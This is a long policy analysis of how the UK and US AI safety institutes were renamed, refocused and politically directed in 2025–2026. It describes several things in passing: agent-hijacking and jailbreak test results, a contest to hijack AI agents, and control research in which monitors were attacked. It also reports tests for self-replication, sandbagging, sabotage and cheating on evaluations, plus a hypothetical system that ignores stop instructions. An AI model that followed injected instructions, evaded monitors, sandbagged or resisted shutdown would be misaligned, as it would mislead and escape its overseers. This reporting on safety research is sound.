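Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the American change on 3 June. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). This described the old institute poorly, since it could not regulate or censor anybody. In an opinion piece posted by Harvard's Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick also promised to keep AI systems secure to national security standards.

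The department gave the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation six tasks, several of which continued the old institute's work. Staff would still write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with labs and test models for dangerous abilities. They would also coordinate tests with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

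The other tasks were much more about international competition. Staff would compare American and "adversary" AI systems and assess how widely people were adopting foreign ones. They would check adversaries' systems for foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and try to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

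Two details of the wording matter to people worried about loss of control. The department told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A tester can show that a model helps to write malware, but nobody can prove in advance that a future model will escape its developers. Testers may still look for early signs of escape, such as a model copying itself, but managers could cite the phrase as a reason to put that work last. The department also asked for checks on covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, although an American model could deceive its users or carry a secret loyalty too.

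Reactions differed widely. The trade publication MeriTalk headlined its article *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, but reported that Lutnick had indicated he would not abandon safety concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped lead the 2024 campaign for the institute, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But a month later, Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* that the change was a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

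### The institutes before and after

| | UK before | UK after | US before | US after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Misuse, societal harms, safeguards and loss of control | Serious risks with security implications; loss of control kept, bias dropped | Standards and tests for safety and security; authenticating AI content | Voluntary standards; tests for "demonstrable risks"; assessing foreign AI; promoting US standards |
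| Budget | £100 million for the original taskforce | £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review; £66 million a year by 2026 | Up to $10 million to set it up | $10 million a year (2026) |
| Staff | 23 technical researchers (February 2024) | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | New executive team, with a head of AI safety (April 2024) | "Tiny", with no permanent leader (November 2026) |
| Research on loss of control | A testing area from the start; safety case team from 2024 | Alignment and control teams; self-replication tests; £27 million in grants | Little sign of it in published work | Not among the named risks; some work on agents that cheat in tests |
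| Publications | Joint pre-deployment tests with the US institute | Research agenda; *Frontier AI Trends Report*; persuasion study | Joint pre-deployment tests with the UK institute; draft guidelines on misuse | Reports on Chinese models; agent security; testing methods |
| Partners | Labs, safety non-profits, security services | The same, plus the Home Office and funders of alignment research | Labs, the UK institute, an international network | The same, with more emphasis on defence and intelligence agencies |

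The British government did not shrink its institute after renaming it. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would receive £240 million from the settlement of June 2025, enough for more than three and a half years at £66 million a year. The technical staff more than quadrupled between early 2024 and 2026, though some of that growth came before the renaming. The American institute had very little money under either name.

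The British institute also continued some of its research on society. Its May 2025 research agenda included social disruption and AI's influence on people's opinions, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, described a persuasion study with more than 76,000 participants, which its researchers published in *Science*. By then they had tested more than 30 frontier models. Ministers singled out bias, but the institute continued to study manipulation, which the founding document had put in the same category.

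NIST's list of the American institute's publications shows most clearly how its work changed. Under the old name, the publications included joint pre-deployment tests with the British institute and two drafts of guidelines on preventing misuse. Under the new name, staff published several reports on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. They also kept doing technical work that would have suited the old institute, on the statistics of AI testing, monitoring models already in use, and agents that cheat in evaluations. The joint work with Britain continued into 2026. The institute's mandate has hardly changed since June 2025. After the 2026 renaming, officials kept almost the same list of tasks but replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

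The institute also kept finding flaws in leading US models. It worked with the British institute, several labs and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, on data from a public hacking contest. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, and at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 frontier models targeted.

### Did British alignment research grow?

It grew considerably in the first year after the renaming, both inside the institute and through grants, but had lost some of its leading people by mid-2026.

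The work had begun under the old name. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) recalls helping to start a safety case team in 2024, shortly after he arrived, and later splitting it into several teams. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, broken into claims that each need evidence. Some of the institute's research was on control, which means preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. No lab had such defences when this research began, so one group of researchers simulated them while another tried to defeat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose.

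In *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, published in May 2025, the institute's alignment researchers said they would focus on AI systems that pursue very harmful courses of action by themselves and "are not under human control". This is clearly different from work on ordinary crime. A job advertisement from UK AISI (2025) the next month called the alignment team an "exciting new team".

The team planned to sketch safety cases for promising alignment methods, identify the claims that nobody could yet support, and fund specialists to work on those gaps. It began with honesty, because many routes to disaster involve an AI system deceiving people. The training method it started with was debate, in which AI systems argue about a question under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The researchers wanted a mathematical guarantee that such training would produce honest systems given enough data,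 time and computing power, but they admitted they were far from one. In some versions of debate, a dishonest system can quickly construct an argument so convoluted that an honest opponent would need exponentially more time to refute it.

The grants came through the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that the institute launched in July 2025. It started with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and offered up to £1 million per project. That was a large sum for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put spending by Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, at around $12 million a year. Amazon contributed computing credits to the Alignment Project, and other backers included Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and several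 philanthropic funders.

By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which the institute and its partners funded 60. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI in check. British taxpayers provided only part of the money. OpenAI alone gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

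The institute also measured whether the danger was growing. Its researchers test for abilities that a model would need to evade human control, such as copying itself. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported that models' success rate on the self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The researchers also tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly during an evaluation. In April 2026 the institute published an update on its tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

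The expansion then faltered. The government had promised a second round of alignment grants for summer 2026, but by August UK AISI had posted on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though other academic grants would follow. In June, Irving and several members of the alignment team announced that they were starting a non-profit. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, Irving and colleagues (2026) wrote that they planned to base much of it in Berkeley and raise at least $100 million.

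These departures don't look like a protest. Irving gave family reasons for leaving, called the institute his favourite job so far, and said he would stay on as an adviser. He also thought that friction with the rest of government had eased in many ways. He wrote that the room for useful government action had seemed to shrink for a while before it "expanded enormously", but he didn't link the shrinking to the renaming. The departure of the chief scientist and other alignment researchers is still a serious loss for a team that was new a year earlier, and may help explain why there was no second round of grants.

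### The DeepSeek evaluation

The American institute's new tasks soon led to a debatable report, an evaluation of DeepSeek published on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention that January. The White House chose the subject, since Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the institute to evaluate Chinese frontier models.

The evaluators compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The two sides were about level on science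 and general knowledge, according to the trade site iHLS. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

One of the security tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's orders. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Another test covered jailbreaking, in which the user tries to trick the model. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

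The evaluators also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. When Lutnick announced the findings, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

The fiercest criticism came from Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without built-in refusals and so has a stake in the argument. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation of DeepSeek a "political hit piece" and pointed out that the evaluators had found no backdoors or spyware. He accused them of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model on one's own computer, which does not. He also complained that they had left out other open models, not tested American models for American bias, and relied partly on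 private benchmarks that nobody else could check.

It's true that a downloaded model doesn't send data to China, and Lutnick ignored the difference in his broad warning about foreign AI. But *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the evaluators ran downloaded copies, so the weaknesses they found are in the models and would remain on an American server. An agent that sends a user's passwords to a criminal is a security problem wherever it runs. Hartford was also wrong that the evaluators had included no other open model, since gpt-oss is one, although they left out well-known rivals such as Llama and Mistral.

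Outsiders can't check the institute's private benchmarks, but developers can't train their models on the answers either. When the institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, the model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public programming test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which the institute had built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Someone who looked only at the public test would have thought the two models much closer than they were.

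The jailbreaking result is harder to interpret. It matters to a business that puts a DeepSeek chatbot in front of customers, but it matters less for terrorism because users can strip the safeguards from an open model anyway, as NIST's 2026 *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* notes. The result on party narratives has the weakest connection to security. Censorship in a model is worth measuring, but a fair test would also have asked the American models about politically sensitive American subjects.

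The DeepSeek evaluation mixed security testing with trade policy. The hijacking tests were security testing, and the institute had already run such tests on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had not invented them to embarrass a Chinese company. But comparisons of price and market share are little help in judging whether a model is dangerous, and Lutnick's announcement was openly promotional. Others used the findings in a similar way. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, took them as a sign that the United States "appears to be winning". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* used them to argue for restrictions, but conceded that open models have some security advantages.

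The evidence so far suggests that politicians chose the subject and wrote the headline, but that the institute's measurements were mostly sound. Its later reports include two findings that officials who wanted only bad news about Chinese AI would not have published. Although its staff found DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind the American frontier, they also found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the earlier finding on cost. They also judged that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open models.

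### Loss of purpose, narrowing or relabelling?

People have read the renamings in three main ways. The first is that the institutes lost their purpose. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut out bias. He feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed and that this could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". They were largely right about bias, because Kyle confirmed the cut and offered only a partial substitute.

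The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, had a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the risks of using frontier models in defence. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could give such systems a "clean chit" before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The British institute's public findings that year did not clear the systems it tested, since its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described vulnerabilities in every one. Khlaaf's concern about defence remains, because a ministry can buy a system with known vulnerabilities, and the public is least likely to see tests done for the armed forces.

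A second reading, close to the government's own, is that Britain narrowed its institute's work to the gravest risks. Beaumont wrote of a "clearer, more focused remit". Someone who supported the institute because of extinction risk might well welcome this, since researchers who aren't testing for bias could work on deception. The growth of alignment research fits this reading, and so does a parliamentary answer from Baroness Lloyd in October 2025, which listed risks from autonomous systems among the institute's concerns. The criminal misuse team fits less well, because fraud and child abuse, though terribly harmful, are not the kind of catastrophe that had worried most supporters. The team also shows that a focus on "security" can add tasks as well as remove them.

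This reading is wrong for the United States. The Commerce Department did narrow the list of dangers, but it left out the one that most worried many supporters. It also added foreign competition and standards to the institute's remit.

The third reading is that officials changed the name to protect the work. The sequence of events in Britain supports this. Ministers adopted language that would please Washington, Hogarth said that little had changed, and funding and alignment research then grew. But the same events would have followed if Kyle believed that "security" was the better description, and neither he nor Hogarth has said publicly that the new name was meant to protect the work.

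The case for protective relabelling in the United States rests mainly on the institute's survival. Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and no law protected the institute, so it could easily have disappeared. It kept its place in NIST, its voluntary agreements with labs and part of its technical programme. Americans for Responsible Innovation had good reason to be relieved, although a group that had campaigned for the institute was also likely to see the outcome favourably. The institute survived with new duties that a supporter worried about a race with China might not want to help with at all. An institute that tells ministers they are eight months ahead gives them some reason to slow down, but Lutnick had already used the first DeepSeek report to celebrate American dominance.

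## How far have politicians taken control of the institutes' work?

In 2025 politicians changed the American institute's tasks but mostly left its measurements alone. In 2026 the White House removed the institute's new director, halted most of its public reports and made major decisions about frontier models with little regard for its tests. In September the White House also asked two labs to withhold new models from the British institute. British ministers moved their own institute closer to the prime minister, though nothing public suggests they have tampered with its findings.

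When a democratic government directs an institute in the ordinary way, someone announces the decision, gives a reason and answers for it. Officials who use an institute for their own ends usually have to hide what they did or give a reason that doesn't fit the facts. Much of what happened in 2026 fits neither description well, because officials contradicted one another or changed course within weeks. Disorganisation can stop good testing as effectively as deliberate interference can, but supporters have more reason to hope it is temporary.

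### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the American institute. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal, gives the department's milder account, in which officials picked somebody else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to "move in a different direction". The new choice was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

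Burns probably lost his post because of his ties to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared it a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked at the company. The Hill also blamed his Anthropic ties, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

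If these reports are right, this is the clearest case of political capture in 2026. There is a reasonable argument against letting someone who has just left a lab run the tests of that lab's models, and British critics had made a similar one about Paul Christiano's ties to OpenAI. But officials worried about a conflict of interest would have raised it before they hired Burns, whose work history was public. Removing him because his former employer had quarrelled with the administration means choosing testers by the politics of the labs they come from. A more elaborate plan is less likely, because Fall was an experienced science administrator and the White House apparently hadn't checked Burns's last job until he had started the new one.

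### A deleted announcement

On 5 May the institute announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. Its staff would look for weaknesses to cyberattack, risks of military misuse and other threats to national security. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that by the following Monday the link to the announcement led to an error page. According to a source cited in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), institute staff had received an order to take the page down, with no explanation.

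Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an August CNN article based on interviews with officials and people in the industry, reported that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Officials then told the institute to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies. Some people in the administration wanted the National Security Agency (NSA), which already worked with the institute, to take charge of testing. Others replied that only the institute had the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

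This looks like a turf war. The institute had publicised agreements on a subject the White House had not yet settled, and rivals for the job had an interest in keeping the institute quiet. Removing a web page did little harm, since two sources told Transformer that the testing continued. Keeping the institute out of meetings did more harm, because some of the government's most knowledgeable people on frontier models could not advise the officials writing the new rules.

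### The June order on early access

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gives the main jobs to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). They develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A lab can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the lab and the government choose together which partners get early access. Labs take part voluntarily, and under one clause the order does not authorise any licensing requirement.

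The order doesn't mention the institute. The lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, so the director is the institute's only guaranteed route into the process. A draft from May left the commerce secretary out of the consultation, according to a comparison by BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The draft would also have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

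People worried about loss of control have another reason to be disappointed, because a model qualifies under the order based only on its hacking ability. The government would have no claim to early access to a model that deceived its operators but was only moderately good at hacking.

The order itself is an ordinary way for an elected government to direct its agencies. Trump signed it, and the NSA is a sensible place to test AI models' hacking abilities. The government also published the order, so critics could read it and object. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, argued that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a response to AI risks across the whole government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not make clear who should do technical work such as building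 the tests.

The way the White House carried out the order is harder to defend. It finished the detailed framework for labs in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials showed it to selected companies at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped labs from sharing them with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Because the framework is unpublished, voters can't object to what it says, and legislators can't easily check whether officials apply it equally to every lab.

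### Export controls and approved customers

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models. One was Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public since April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The other was Fable 5, the public version. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and how the company switched off both models for every customer to comply.

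According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that models already on the market carried the same risk. The Wall Street Journal traced the government's letter to concerns that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised with the White House. The department lifted its ban at the end of the month, and the models returned on 1 July.

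By then the White House had also intervened at OpenAI. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI objected that this approach was not sustainable.

In July CNBC reported that the government was also deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had previously chosen who could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. The approval process was part of Gold Eagle,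 a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

Transformer, the main source on what the institute did in June, describes it as only "peripherally involved" in the export controls and the GPT-5.6 decision. Transformer is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so it comes from the same circles as many of the institute's supporters. Any bias it has is probably towards the view that the government should have listened to the institute more. But its account agrees with CNN's and CNBC's, and it includes the small part the institute did play.

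| Decision | Who made it | The institute's known part | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-access order, 2 June | Trump | None in the text; NIST's director advises | Whether institute staff help to build the classified tests |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable 5, 12 June | Commerce Department, amid a struggle among presidential advisers | Apparently tested the model days earlier; Fall received a briefing and later met Anthropic | What the tests found, and whether Fall favoured the ban |
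| Restricted release of GPT-5.6, late June | White House | Peripheral | What evidence persuaded officials to allow a full release |
| Approval of partners, July | White House | None known; the Gold Eagle announcement did not name it | How officials choose, and whether they ask for technical advice |

The evidence that the export controls were revenge on Anthropic is mixed. The administration restricted OpenAI two weeks later, although Hegseth had not labelled OpenAI a risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access to Anthropic's models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Bessent had also clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNN reported that when an interviewer asked Trump whether Anthropic was a national security threat, he answered, "Well,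 not now, but a week ago, maybe".

Disorganisation explains these events better than capture does. The government had found a possible danger and had no procedure for handling it, so the outcome depended on who reached the president. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted by CNN, accepted that national security requires discretion but was struck by the "absence of any meaningful process". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous, or what would make them safe enough.

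This disorganisation also makes capture more likely. PYMNTS reports that industry representatives told Politico they were reluctant to press the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them. Companies that can't tell which rules apply to them have a strong reason to please the officials who decide, much as Thierer warned.

The American institute had little influence in these episodes. Its staff apparently tested a model just before the government took it off the market, but the results seem to have made little difference. This weakens the argument that an institute provides oversight. It also weakens the fear that supporters would help to build a means of state control, because officials took control through export law and private pressure and hardly used the institute.

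### The halt in public reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the new order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use Mythos and similar models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

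Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials in *CAISI Letter*. He agreed that the NSA had an important part to play, but argued that open findings help other researchers. He noted that the institute had published DeepSeek's security flaws so that developers and businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese AI, and asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible". In August Khanna (2026), a Democrat, sent the commerce secretary questions to answer by 1 September. His main complaint was that the institute no longer published what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under Trump's AI Action Plan it was supposed to study the subject and publish as appropriate.

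The halt was partial. In July the American and British institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. But ABC News wrote in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

Some secrecy about dangerous models is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a general halt, since testers can report that a safeguard failed without explaining how to break it. The stated reason for the pause is also weaker now. Officials said it would last while they implemented the order, but they finished the framework in early August.

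The halt looks more like a blanket instruction from security officials, who prefer to publish nothing, than partisan censorship. Propaganda in Chinese models was among the findings the administration had been happiest to publicise in 2025, and a political censor would probably have kept publishing it. But the halt has made political capture harder to detect. If an official now softened a finding about a favoured American lab, legislators and journalists would have no published report in which to notice it. The halt therefore probably damaged oversight more than anything else that happened to the American institute in 2026.

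### Fall's resignation

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent successor "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). It had not named one by November.

A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but when the department announced it in April, its spokesman called Fall the institute's "next Director", praised his scientific leadership and didn't suggest that he would leave soon. Khanna overstated the case that Fall was forced out. In one of his questions he wrote that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but in the body of his letter he wrote only that Fall resigned. Without better evidence, the resignation doesn't show that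 politicians took control of the institute's work.

The long vacancy matters more than Fall's motives. An acting head with a much larger agency to run has little time to argue for the institute in Washington, and one AI policy expert told Gold it would take "a missionary" to do the job. The institute may also have lost its best-known scientist, Paul Christiano. Transformer still listed him as head of AI safety in the summer, but by late August Gold described him as "previously" the institute's senior technical adviser.

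### A new name and a line to the White House

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, and that autumn the American institute was renamed CAISSI. A president may rename an office, and the institute kept nearly the same tasks.

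The change in who gives the institute instructions may prove more important. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. The sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect people still working there. The report doesn't identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff only brief the president's advisers or need their approval before acting.

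Critics fear that politics could influence decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. On this view, staff who know that the president's advisers will read their draft may leave out an awkward result without being asked. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for the institute's funding in 2024, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

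Others think the arrangement could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The institute was formally independent of the White House in June, yet the people deciding the fate of Mythos took little notice of it, which gives this view some support. A direct line to the White House might at least get its staff included in such discussions. The British institute shows that closeness to politicians can work. Jade Leung, one of its leaders, has also been the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer found the institute better connected across government than the American one.

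The money had not arrived by November. Beyond its usual $10 million, the institute had only a temporary loan from a federal technology fund, which brought its total for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer. The administration also had not said who would check whether labs kept to the "tremendous self-policing" that Trump had asked of them in September, though the institute would have been an obvious choice.

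The risk depends heavily on the White House's line to the American institute being informal and on the institute no longer publishing its results. Leung's role as an adviser is public, and her colleagues still publish theirs. If White House aides instruct the American institute's staff by telephone and the results stay inside the government, Congress has no document to request and no published finding to compare with the draft. Nobody has shown that the White House has changed a result, but this arrangement would make it easy to do so. A bill in Congress to write the institute into law had not passed.

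### Britain loses access to new American models

The British institute depends on American companies for most of the models it tests. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. Anthropic said the model was available only to some American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to "domestic and international partners" as quickly as possible.

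On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, as Stan (2026) recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations.

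An unnamed senior official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the labs shared the models with partners. That is sensible if a model can find flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The official also said that the labs were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The claim about policy is hard to check because the White House has kept its framework secret. It fits the wording of the June order, which gives the government access to a model before "other trusted partners", if officials count the British institute among those partners. But British testers had found several vulnerabilities in Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, which the labs listed in the documents accompanying those models. If the policy existed before September, it did not stop the institute from doing useful work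 on earlier models.

Anthropic appears to have complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that the company had declined to submit. OpenAI declined to comment, and the published accounts do not establish whether it held back the two GPT-6 models. The reports do not mention the American institute playing any part, although it had agreed to share research and testing with its British counterpart, and the two had tested Kimi K3 together in July. It is also unclear which agency was to carry out the American review.

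On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The next day British ministers confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, following work with the labs and the US government. Neither government explained what had changed. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models had by then been on the market for nearly three weeks, so if British testers had waited for the release, their findings came too late to influence it.

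The request was partly ordinary direction, since a government may want to secure its own networks first. But officials made it in private, justified it anonymously and abandoned it within weeks, which again suggests disorganisation. It was not political capture of the British institute, because nobody tried to change the institute's conclusions. It was still dangerous, because a foreign government stopped some of the institute's work with a request that apparently had no legal force. Anthropic had lost its two best models for more than two weeks in June under the same administration, so it had little reason to test how voluntary the request was.

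### Who controls the British institute?

Since July 2026 the British institute has belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, speaks for the government about the institute's work and announced the return of testing in October. The prime minister's AI Taskforce leads wider work on the subject. So the British institute is probably as close to the head of government as the American one, but the government moved it openly, as part of a published reorganisation.

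Politicians could have a strong influence over who leads the British institute. It is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so no law gives its director a fixed term or Parliament a say in the choice. Its interim director in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. A year later the director was Henry de Zoete. It is unclear from public documents whether ministers or senior civil servants made the final choice in either case. Nothing like the removal of Burns has happened in Britain, but the main thing preventing it is the restraint of the people in office.

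The institute has published findings unwelcome to labs and to itself. It has reported vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and published a report on its own hacking test that went wrong in July. According to Stan, De Zoete also acknowledged publicly that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, at a time when his government was trying to stay on good terms with Washington. A halt like the one the White House imposed on the American institute would have prevented all of this.

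British ministers have also used their authority to promote concerns that the institutes' supporters share. In October Narayan told labs not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The government said it would consider covering loss of control in its rules for protecting essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from cyber threats. A minister who sets such priorities is directing the institute as much as one who tells it to drop its work on bias, so supporters who welcome the first instruction can't object to the second merely because it came from a politician.

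These cases don't show what would happen if a finding hurt the government. Suppose that, a month before an election, the institute discovered that an AI system ministers had bought for the health service would ignore instructions to stop. No law requires ministers to let it publish the result, and the director would have to decide whether to argue for publication with people who could replace him.

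## Has working closely with the labs produced oversight?

Working with the labs has produced real but limited oversight. In 2025 testers from both institutes found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and the labs made repairs, in one case within a working day. The repairs made some widely used products harder to misuse, but neither lab reported delaying a release because of the findings. British ministers have also used their institute's results, though it is harder to show that the results changed their minds.

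### What a lab agrees to

The testing agreements are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first American ones in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the American institute had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The older agreements are memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Such documents record what each side intends to do but usually aren't legally binding.

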